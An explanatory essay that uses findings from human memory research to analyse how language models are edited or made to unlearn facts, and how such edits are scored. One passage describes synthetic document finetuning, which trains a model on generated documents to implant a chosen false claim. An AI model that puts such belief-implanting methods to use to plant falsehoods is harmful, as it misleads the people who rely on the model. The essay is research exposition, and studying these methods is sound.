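# What Human Memory Research Suggests About the Side Effects of Editing a Language Model's Knowledge

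## How people and language models store facts, and how models are edited

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model says about a particular fact without retraining the model from the start. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, and training on very large amounts of text teaches it many facts, such as capitals, birth dates and who runs which company. Some of those facts were wrong to begin with, some go out of date, and some, such as a person's private details, are ones the developer would rather the model did not have. Retraining for each correction costs far too much, so researchers have built methods that change a fact directly. A related family of methods, called unlearning, tries to remove knowledge.

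The hard part of editing a model is telling whether the edit worked. The model may give the new answer to the question its editor tried but the old answer to another question about the same fact. It may also give the new answer every time but get a related fact wrong. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for about a century, because a person's answer to one question is poor evidence of what they remember. Their experiments provide useful distinctions for checking an edited model and some predictions about what will go wrong.

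### What people store and what they rebuild

In his 1932 book *Remembering*, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued against the everyday view of memory as a storehouse where people put experiences and later fetch them. His best-known study used *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American folktale that English readers found disjointed. According to LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett's studies*, students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read the story twice at normal speed, wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, and then did so again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years.

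The idea of memory as a storehouse easily explains why people left things out, but what they added is harder to explain, as Hirst (2022) points out in *Breaking from the Past*. Many readers recalled that the tale took place on an island, though the story has only rivers and canoes. Near the end, "something black" comes out of one character, and readers often recalled this as foaming at the mouth or vomiting. The changes made the tale more like the stories English readers already knew. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory each time rather than fetch a stored trace of the event. They build it from general knowledge shaped by past experience (which he called "schemata"), their present attitude and the cues around them. This view is now called reconstructive memory. Later versions give stored traces a larger role. Hirst cites findings that the brain's trace of an event can change whenever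 a person recalls it.

*Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes Bartlett's earlier work on perception, in which he also saw people fill in material this way. He showed people a simple design for a fraction of a second and had them draw it. Someone who called the shape a pick-axe drew it with pointed prongs, while someone who called it a turf-cutter gave it a rounded blade.

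Bartlett's experiments were loose by modern standards, and for decades nobody managed to replicate the story result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing subjects on the same story after 15 minutes, one week and six months. Subjects forgot more as time passed, and a growing share of what they still recalled was distorted. The effect is real but easy to overstate. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) disputes the common reading that he showed memory to be inherently unreliable, and notes that he gave several examples of detailed and accurate recall. A reconstructed memory can be accurate, so calling recall "reconstructive" doesn't imply any particular rate of error.

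Psychologists also sort memories by what they concern. Episodic memory is memory for events a person has lived through, such as hearing a particular story on a particular afternoon. Semantic memory is memory for general facts. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it. Endel Tulving proposed the distinction in 1972, and it has had critics since. Hintzman (1984), for example, questioned in the subtitle of *Episodic versus semantic memory* whether its time had passed. The distinction is still useful here because the facts that people edit in models are semantic, while Bartlett's readers were recalling an episode.

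The most useful distinction for judging an edit is between storage, which is whether information is still held, and access, which is whether a given cue can bring it out. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) separated the two in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, which tested 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. The pupils heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words grouped by category, with each category's name spoken before its words ("crimes", then "treason, theft"). Half of them then wrote down the words they could recall on a sheet of numbered blank lines, while the other half used a sheet with the category names printed on it. Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so any difference between them had to arise at the test.

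On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, pupils given the printed category names recalled an average of 19.8 more words than pupils without them, a gain of 126 per cent. Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that lucky guesses could account for less than a tenth of the gain on another list, where the gain was much smaller. When the pupils who had worked without cues took a second test with the names, their scores rose on eight of the nine lists. Pupils who had the names both times did not improve (21.17 words, then 21.20). Changing the cue is therefore a better way to look for missing knowledge than repeating the question. Tulving and Pearlstone insisted that failure to produce a word under one cue does not show that the word has gone from memory.

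### How a transformer answers a factual question

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower is written as (Eiffel Tower, located in city, Paris). An edit that moves the tower to Rome changes only the object. This edit is a convenient test case because almost anyone can say what else should change as a result and what should stay the same.

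Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two components that add to them. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network, also called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

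Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where in this stack a fact comes from. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, they add noise to the subject's tokens, which obscures which building the prompt names and makes the right answer less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single internal vector to its value from the normal run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

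Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward networks had a much larger peak effect than attention, 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

This led them to propose a route for factual recall. As the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower", feed-forward networks in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and return a vector that carries facts about it. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris". The subject's vector acts as a key and the returned vector as a value, much as in a lookup table.

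A lookup table is only somewhat like the storehouse that Bartlett rejected, because a single matrix of weights holds a great many of these associations laid over one another. Hirst considers neural networks a good model of Bartlett's theory because learning shifts weights throughout the network and no one unit corresponds to one memory. Hirst contrasts this with a hard drive, from which a user can delete one item and leave the rest intact. The tracing results put transformers somewhere between the two, since some parts of the network matter much more than others for recalling a fact, but many facts share those parts.

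Models also have a short-lived memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, distinguish parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from contextual memory, which forms as the model processes its current input. Methods for changing a fact alter one or the other.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Locate-and-edit methods find the weights thought to hold a fact and change them directly. Meng and colleagues introduced the original method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022, alongside causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, the second of the two weight matrices in the feed-forward network of a chosen middle layer.

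ROME begins by computing a key for the subject. This is the vector k that enters W at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over a set of short random prefixes so that it does not depend on any one context. Next comes the value, v. A search by gradient descent looks for an output vector that makes "Rome" the probable completion, with a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the Tower remains a tower. The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

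W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix. Wk is the old matrix's output for the Tower, so v − Wk is the gap between the old output and the wanted one, and Λ is that gap divided by a single number. C summarises which directions keys usually point in. It is the matrix of keys multiplied by its own transpose, and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited matrix returns the new value for the Tower. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is one column times one row, the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

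The same algebra shows how side effects arise. For another subject with key q, the edit shifts the output by (v − Wk) times (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). This ratio is zero only when q has no overlap with k after C⁻¹ discounts the directions that many keys share. The output for a subject whose key resembles the Tower's will therefore also shift towards Rome.

Two later methods keep this design but change the update. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for many facts at once and divides the change among several layers. After 10,000 edits, the model GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time with MEMIT, against 21.0 per cent with ROME applied one fact after another. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, posted in October 2024 and published in 2025) introduced a method of the same name, which first removes every component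 of the update that would alter the matrix's output for a large sample of keys worth preserving.

The proof of AlphaEdit's protection covers only the sampled keys (drawn from 100,000 Wikipedia facts) and treats very small overlaps as zero. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that performance was stable up to 3,000 successive edits and worse after about 5,000.

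The "locate" step is also in question. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works, and later researchers cite it for the finding that tracing does not reliably identify the best layer to edit. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to make the Eiffel Tower edit in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and examined how the model's internal activity changed. Their method breaks this activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. After the edit, the most probable completion was Rome. New features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the subject, which is where MEMIT makes its changes. Features that had contributed to the old answer disappeared near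 the end of the prompt, including one that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris".

The edit also changed more than the two city names. Features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy appeared, while features for the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared. This suggests that swapping a single object also brings in its associations. However, the evidence comes from one edit, and the tool used to examine it was fitted to the unedited model and tracked the edited one noticeably less well. Only the model's answers can show whether these associations affect what it writes about the Tower.

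### Changing a fact by prompt or by training

The easiest way to edit a model is to state the new fact in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the edit lasts as long as the prompt is there. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of this method. They had one model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each as persuasive as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

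They were mainly interested in synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They start with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. If the claim were that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the description would have to settle details that a triple leaves open, such as whether Italians built the Tower there or the French shipped it. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and critiques and revises them.

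Slocum and colleagues put a short tag in front of each document, mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They added the tags and web pages because the model otherwise kept bringing up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. To give AlphaEdit a comparable task, they had to split the universe context into single-sentence claims, each with a subject, an old object and a new one. This suggests that a locate-and-edit method can take in only a little information at a time. They also compared how far the facts implanted by each method behaved like knowledge from ordinary training, a property they call belief depth, and SDF did much better on most facts.

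Unlearning aims to remove a fact rather than replace it, so a model that has unlearned the Tower's location has no particular city to name. Three approaches are common.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make unwanted text less probable instead of more probable. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and if it runs too long, the model can no longer write sensible text about anything, so practitioners usually train it at the same time on material they want it to keep.

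A preference loss deals with the stopping problem. The best-known version, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the unwanted answer as the rejected option in a comparison and minimises

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

where p is the probability that the model under training gives to the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives to it, β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As p falls far below p₀ the loss approaches zero and the push on the weights fades out.

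Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations without directly training its answers. On text about the unwanted topic, training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, which leaves later layers with little useful information. On other text, a second term in the loss keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

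Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment distinguished what people can recall from what they have stored. All three methods train against the model's output or an intermediate step in producing it, and none includes a check on whether the information is still in the weights.

### The usual scores and their blind spots

Most editing studies report three scores. Meng and colleagues defined the common versions for CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits that they built along with ROME. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, the scores look like this:

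| Score | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (the edit takes) | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Rome is more probable than Paris |
| Generalization (it survives rewording) | "The city where you can visit the Eiffel Tower is" | Rome is more probable than Paris |
| Specificity (it leaves other facts alone) | "The Louvre is located in the city of" | Paris is more probable than Rome |

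Each score means little without the other two. When they used plain finetuning to teach GPT-J each false fact, efficacy reached 100 per cent but specificity fell from 83.0 to 10.3. In the example, the model would now answer "Rome" when asked for the location of nearly anything in Paris.

Efficacy compares two probabilities on one prompt, so a model that gives Rome 2 per cent and Paris 1 per cent passes, though it will most likely write something else. Some studies test whole answers instead, but they use a shortcut called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and has the model predict every token of that answer in a single pass, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with letting models write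 their own answers, and every editing method did worse without teacher forcing, with the weaker methods falling furthest. A high efficacy score also doesn't show whether the old fact is still in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, present evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it.

A test of generalization changes only the wording of the prompt, which still names the Eiffel Tower and has its city as the answer. It does not measure whether the model now puts the Tower in Italy or sends a visitor to the right airport, and it does not cover the reverse question. ROME edits a fact in one direction, so a model that places the Tower in Rome may well leave it off a list of Roman landmarks. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits.

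Specificity scores depend heavily on which other facts the tester picks. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that checks each edit against one unrelated fact, every method tested scored between 23 and 25 per cent, about the same as the unedited model. Several of the same methods did serious damage to neighbouring subjects on CounterFact. Specificity scores should also be compared with the unedited model's score, because unedited models do not reach 100 per cent. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, Llama 3 8B's specificity fell from 89.5 per cent to 69.0 after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits. Efficacy was 99.3 and generalization 93.4, so those two scores alone would not have revealed the damage.

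Even well-chosen neighbours don't test the other facts about the Tower itself. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) tests these by having the edited model write whole passages, which raters then compare with facts that should have survived the edit. Moving the Tower to Rome should not change its completion date, and the Champ de Mars, the park beside it, should still be in Paris. A passage that places the Tower in Rome and then describes the view of the park from the top could therefore be inconsistent, and a score based on single-word answers would not detect this.

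## Which findings about human memory apply to a model

Some findings about human memory give good reason to expect the same effect in a language model, while others give almost none. The difference depends on what causes the effect in people and whether anything in the model works the same way.

Findings about human memory that depend on overlapping storage or on cues are a reasonable guide to how an edited model will behave, because people and models have both in common. People store many memories in the same network of neurons, and similar memories interfere with one another. A model's facts share weights, which is why a ROME edit to one subject also shifts the output for similar ones. Cues also help both retrieve what they have stored. Category names helped the pupils in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment recall words, much as a prompt helps a model produce a fact.

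We have less reason to apply a finding to a model if it depends on the biology of synapses (the connections between neurons), on social pressure or on memories of lived events. A witness may accept a police officer's suggestion to seem helpful. Chat models often agree with users too, but much of that habit comes from training on people's ratings, so studies of witnesses can't predict how strong it will be. People also tend to remember more when they return to the room where they learned something, because their memory of the event includes the room. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France has no comparable memory of learning it.

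At best, this rule predicts the direction of an effect, not its size. It also depends on the human finding being true, which is a separate thing to check.

### Reconsolidation in rats and people

Reconsolidation is a good test of the rule because it seems so relevant to editing. New memories are fragile at first and then become stable through a process called consolidation. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a stable memory makes it fragile again for a few hours, and during that time something else can weaken or rewrite it. If models worked this way, asking an edited model about the Eiffel Tower could weaken the edit.

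The idea dates from 1968 but attracted little interest until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) published *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, they played the tone again a day later in an unfamiliar place, then injected the amygdala, a brain region critical for fear memory, with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The next day the rats showed much less fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone again, or on rats that received it six hours after the reminder. It worked equally well on memories that were 14 days old.

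Researchers can't put anisomycin into people's brains, so most human studies use new learning as the disruption. In the best-known example, which Walker and colleagues published in 2003, people spent the first day practising a short sequence of key taps, such as 41342. On the second day, one group of 16 tapped the old sequence as a reminder and immediately learned a new one. By the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57 per cent. People who skipped either the reminder or the new sequence got better at the old one.

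Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, looked for this effect in seven experiments and did not find it. Four of the experiments, with 64 people, followed the original closely, and one of them used the original researchers' software. Average accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. The other three, with 48 people, replaced tapping with recall of strings that resembled phone numbers or passwords. People who had a reminder before learning the new string later scored 0.64 on the old one, where 1 is perfect recall, and people who had no reminder scored 0.49, so any effect of the reminder was to protect the old memory.

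Chan and LaPaglia's experiments are closer to knowledge editing because they concern declarative memory, the kind that people can put into words. *Impairing Existing Declarative Memory in Humans by Disrupting Reconsolidation* (2013) reports six experiments in which people recalled a memory 48 hours after forming it and then learned something that conflicted with it. This impaired the original memory, but only when the new learning came soon after recall and concerned that specific memory. The impairment lasted at least 24 hours, and confusion about the source of each version could not fully explain it. Chan and LaPaglia concluded that the new learning had rewritten the old memory. However, Hardwicke and colleagues point out that, across this field, worse recall can also mean that people can't retrieve a memory that is still stored.

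Later work has made the theory look weaker. In *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022) list the controls that a convincing study needs, such as checking that the effect disappears without the reminder and that the memory doesn't come back later. They cite an earlier review of 168 human studies, none of which met every criterion. They also argue that the theory's supporters have described its limits so vaguely that almost no result could refute it, since a failed experiment can always be blamed on the wrong kind of reminder.

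The evidence from rats is also uncertain. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) ran seven experiments in which they gave rats one of four drugs after reminding them of a fear memory, and found no memory loss. This doesn't directly contradict Nader's result, because they injected the drugs into the body rather than the amygdala, but earlier studies had reported large effects from injections into the body.

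Supporters do have some positive results. Sinclair and Barense (2019), in *Prediction Error and Memory Reactivation*, argue that a reminder has to contain a surprise. In their own experiment, people watched short videos, such as one of a baseball player hitting a home run. The next day they rewatched videos, some in full and others cut off just before the expected ending, and then watched new ones. They later mixed more details from the new videos into their memories of the interrupted videos than into their memories of the ones replayed in full. But Sinclair and Barense acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of the cellular process in people. They also acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, which is that the reminder brings back the original setting and people attach the new material to it. In *Mechanisms of Memory Updating* (Kiley and Parks, 2022), new material altered old memories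 only when people were in the same mood at every session. This fits an explanation based on cues better than one based on a fragile trace.

The most recent studies still disagree. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) reports that a reminder followed by extinction (repeating the feared cue without the shock) stopped fear from returning. However, this effect appeared soon afterwards and seemed to have a different cause from the longer-lasting effect that reconsolidation theory describes. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) finds that only a minority of later studies replicated the original benefit of a reminder before extinction. One study that failed to replicate it had 244 participants. Reminders may well make some memories easier to change in some conditions, but nobody can reliably say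 which, so reconsolidation is a poor basis for predictions even about people.

### What recall does to a model

A model's weights are normally frozen once it is in use. The model uses its weights to answer a question but does not change them, so recalling a fact cannot make it temporarily easier to change, whatever psychologists eventually conclude about people.

This makes testing easier. A tester can ask an edited model about the Tower thousands of times without weakening the edit. If the answers vary, the cause is usually random sampling of the next token or earlier text in the same conversation. The effect of earlier text can look like reconsolidation. Suppose the edited model answers "Rome", the user insists on Paris, and the model says "Paris" from then on. Only the prompt has changed, so the model will go back to "Rome" in a new conversation. Testers should therefore start a new conversation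 for each question, unless they want to know how well the edit stands up to argument.

Recalling a fact can change a model's weights if the model keeps learning while in use, for example because its developer trains it on its own conversations. The model's answers then become training text. Even so, ordinary training has no step that makes a recalled fact fragile. Training on a conversation in which the model said "Rome" should make "Rome" more probable, and would strengthen an old mistake in the same way.

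A tester could check this by choosing facts that the model knows about equally well, having it recall half of them in use, and then giving all of them the same conflicting training. The recalled half would be easier to overwrite if recall made facts fragile, and harder if recall only gave the model more practice with them. Some assistants also keep written notes and revise them from time to time. Those notes can drift with repeated use, much as the retellings of Bartlett's readers did, but this drift is not evidence of a change in the weights.

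### A false memory that larger models avoid

Reconsolidation fails the rule because it depends on biology. Models mostly do not make the error that people make in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, even though this finding seems to pass the rule. In the task, people study lists of related words such as "rest, doze, slumber, bed, nap, dream, snore". Many later remember "sleep", the word that ties the list together, although it was not on the list. With one standard set of lists, people said they had seen the missing words about 70 per cent of the time. The usual explanation is that they retain the gist of the list and rebuild the words from it, or that the related words activate the missing one. Either process could plausibly occur in a network that stores related words in overlapping form.

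de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the task to six open models. The first message contained 12 lists, and the following 168 messages each asked whether a particular word had been on them. The three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, correctly rejected the missing words at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Two of the smaller ones showed some of the human error. Gemma 2 9B rejected every unrelated new word but only 79.8 per cent of the missing words, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 93.2 per cent. Qwen2 7B scored lowest, at 68.3 per cent, but it did no better on unrelated new words, so its problem was a general tendency to say yes. Without the unrelated words as a control, its result would have looked like the strongest false memory of all.

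Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a small effect in a larger model. GPT-4.1 labelled 11.4 per cent of the missing words as seen, compared with 5.3 per cent of other new words. They describe this as highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but the rate is far below the 70 per cent found in people. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected every missing word.

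The lists were in the prompt throughout the test, so the model was like a person taking a memory test with the list still on the table. These results concern contextual memory, while an edited fact is in the weights, so we can't conclude from them that models don't make errors of this kind.

A fairer test would train the model on the lists and then question it with an empty prompt. Even that test would require a memory of which words were on which list on a particular occasion, which models lack. Someone checking an edit would learn more by testing whether the model now makes related claims that the training documents left out. For example, if the documents put the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leave out who built it, the tester can check whether the edited model now names an Italian engineer. Asking who built an unrelated French monument would help distinguish a false association from general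 damage.

### Fast and slow learning

Two computational theories give firmer grounds for expecting errors when information is stored in the weights. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the first in 1995, in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, to explain why the brain appears to have two memory systems. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, quickly stores single experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

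Researchers took a small artificial neural network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including some birds and fish, and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it knew about other animals, which psychologists call catastrophic interference. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, the network learned more slowly and kept its earlier knowledge. Based on these results, they proposed that the hippocampus does this mixing for the brain by holding the new experience separately and replaying it to the neocortex over a long period, in between other experiences.

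A language model's weights resemble the slow system, since ordinary training also mixes many kinds of text. A direct edit is like training on the penguin alone, because it forces one new fact into shared weights without revisiting the old facts. The theory predicts that this will damage related facts. Editing methods have partial substitutes for the mixing, such as AlphaEdit's protection of a sample of keys. Adding ordinary web pages to the synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, is much closer to what McClelland and colleagues had in mind.

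McClelland showed in 2013 that the same sort of network can learn a new animal quickly and with little interference if the animal fits what the network has already learned. An edit that contradicts much of what a model has learned should do more harm than one that fits, so a tester who tries only plausible edits will probably underestimate the damage.

A language model has no counterpart to replay, since no process later copies information from the prompt into its weights. A person's new memory may become more stable over the following weeks, but an edit to a frozen model does not.

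Spens and Burgess (2024) developed the idea of two systems further in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. In their computer model, a network that represents the hippocampus stores each event after one exposure. It then replays the stored events to a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each event into a short code and rebuild the event from that code. To do this well, the second network must learn what events usually look like. Once trained, it can rebuild an event without the original record, but it fills gaps with whatever is typical. The first network can keep the unusual details that the second predicts badly.

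This puts Bartlett's view of memory in a form that researchers can run and test. It also produces the word-list error. Spens and Burgess trained the second network on simple stories as background knowledge and then on the word lists. When cued to recall a list, the network often added the related word that was not on it. This network had to rebuild the list from its weights, whereas the chat models had the list in their context.

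The simulation used a variational autoencoder rather than a transformer, so it doesn't show that a language model will make the same error. But it gives a specific reason to look for one, because a system that has compressed many examples into shared weights tends to fill the gaps in a partial memory with typical details. For the relocated Eiffel Tower, those would be details typical of Rome or of the old Paris landmark. A tester is most likely to find them by asking for a long description, since a one-word answer leaves few gaps to fill.

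### Borrowed terms and borrowed designs

Many papers on unlearning use the language of human memory. Readers can quickly judge whether the comparison matters by deleting the memory terms and seeing whether any prediction or measurement changes.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) presents a method that trades off a model's usefulness against how much its output reveals about the data to be removed. Xu and Strohmer say the principle was inspired by a process of "blur + reinforce" in human memory, and they cite research on reconsolidation and on deliberately suppressing memories as "intuitive and empirical support". The method and its theorems don't depend on this research. Nor can the research support the method, because the reconsolidation findings are disputed and many of the suppression studies show only that a memory has become harder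 to retrieve.

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took image generators that had supposedly unlearned a concept, retrained them briefly on a few pictures of it, and measured how much came back. They call it "short-term forgetting" when the concept returns quickly and "long-term forgetting" when it doesn't. These labels are misleading, because short-term memory in psychology holds information for seconds, which has little to do with how fast a network relearns. The measurement is useful, though, and resembles savings experiments, in which people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. After one unlearning method, a test for nudity found 20 per cent as many cases as in the original model, and brief retraining raised this to 68 per cent. After another, the figure stayed at zero, but that method had also badly damaged the model's other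 pictures.

Cao and colleagues borrow a whole design from human memory research for their experiments on the fan effect. The effect is that people are slower, and sometimes less accurate, at recognising a fact about a person or place when they have learned many other facts about the same one. The number of facts that share a cue is its "fan". In ACT-R, a computational theory of human memory, the link from a cue to a fact has strength S − ln(fan), where S is a constant, so each additional fact weakens the links to all the others. Because this explanation rests on shared cues, the rule gives a reason to expect the effect to carry over to a model, and the explanation predicts something a tester can measure.

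GPT-4.1 studied pairs of invented object and location names, then had to distinguish them from new combinations of the same names. Each name appeared in between 1 and 20 studied pairs, a number called its fan. As fan rose from 1 to 20, the model still recognised nearly all the studied pairs (97.0 per cent at fan 1 and 98.8 per cent at fan 20), but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9 to 52.5 per cent. Because the names were invented, the model was unlikely to be relying on facts from training. Testing in random order separated the effect of fan from that of conversation length, which also increased false acceptances.

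Interference therefore appeared even with the whole list in the prompt, but the studied pairs became no harder to recognise, which is not quite what the formula alone would suggest. This is a reason to test an edited model on false combinations of familiar names as well as true facts. A model may still agree that the Louvre is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome, but also agree that the Louvre is in Rome. Cao and colleagues tested facts in the prompt, so a separate experiment is needed to find out whether edits to the weights cause the same error. Their design needs little change for this. Researchers could make the edits, clear the prompt and ask about both kinds of pair.

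## Testing whether the old fact survives the edit

A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have lost the fact that it is in Paris, or it may still contain both answers and give only the new one. The usual scores can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they record only which answer the model gives. Psychologists have argued for half a century about the same question in eyewitness memory, and during that debate they developed a test that also works on models.

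It grew out of experiments on how information people receive after an event changes what they report. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest, in which people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. Those who heard that the cars had "smashed into each other" gave higher estimates than those who heard that the cars had "hit each other". A week later, the "smashed" group were also more likely to report broken glass, although the films showed none.

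In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian, across five experiments and a pilot. Some people later received misleading information about a detail, such as a mention of a yield sign when the slides had shown a stop sign. They were then less accurate, both when they answered yes or no and when they chose between the two signs. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

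Loftus thought that the new detail could change the stored memory itself. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this bothered many psychologists, because according to the textbooks of the time, stored memories were permanent and people forgot things only by failing to retrieve them. In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) use "destructive updating" to mean that new information alters the old memory, and "coexistence" to mean that the old memory survives but the person can't get at it. Someone editing a model faces the same question of whether the edit changed the stored fact or only the model's access to it.

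### How the modified test works

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the misinformation effect could appear even if the new information did nothing to the old memory. Their subjects saw slides of a maintenance man entering an office and repairing a chair with a tool such as a hammer. Some of them later read that the tool was a screwdriver, while the others read only about "a tool". In the standard test, people then choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. Some people never noticed the hammer, and those of them who read about a screwdriver will naturally choose it.

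McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore used a modified test that leaves out the screwdriver and offers a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the text. People who still remember the hammer can choose it, but those who remember only the screwdriver have to guess, as they would if they had forgotten the hammer without ever reading about a screwdriver.

Suppose that 40 people in 100 remember the hammer. Of the other 60, half adopt the screwdriver if they read about it, and half have nothing to go on. The number in each group who choose the hammer is then:

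| Group | Either test, no misinformation | Standard test, misled | Modified test, misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who remember the hammer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 who adopt the screwdriver if they read about it | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 30 who have nothing to go on | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total correct | 70 | 55 | 70 |

Misinformation lowers the standard score by 15 points, although nobody has lost a memory. The modified score stays at 70.

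This example assumes that people who remember the hammer always choose it, that only people who don't remember it adopt the suggestion, and that everyone without a usable memory guesses evenly. The first assumption may be wrong, since some people may remember both tools but trust the experimenter's account more than their own memory, which lowers the standard score further. The modified test still scores these people correctly, because they prefer the hammer to the wrench. Uneven guessing is a bigger problem for the modified test. If reading about a screwdriver makes a wrench seem more likely than a hammer, the score will fall for a reason unrelated to memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza reduced this problem by showing different groups different tools.

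The modified test also understates any real loss, because people who have forgotten the original still guess correctly half the time. If m is the share of people who remember it, the expected score is m + (1 − m)/2. When 10 people in 100 lose the memory, the score falls by only 5 points.

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this test. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists their results, in which accuracy averaged 74.5 per cent without misinformation and 71.5 per cent with it. The misled group did worse in four experiments and better in two, and no single difference was statistically significant. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impaired the original memory.

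### Replies and later evidence

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied that a choice between two items was too crude to reveal a small loss. They described an experiment by William Benzing in which people spread points among several options according to how confident they were in each. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and three other tools 10 each, while someone guessing would give all four tools 25. On this test, misled people did worse even when the suggested tool was not an option. The effect was much smaller than on the standard test, so McCloskey and Zaragoza were right that much of the usual effect comes from people who had no memory of the original to lose.

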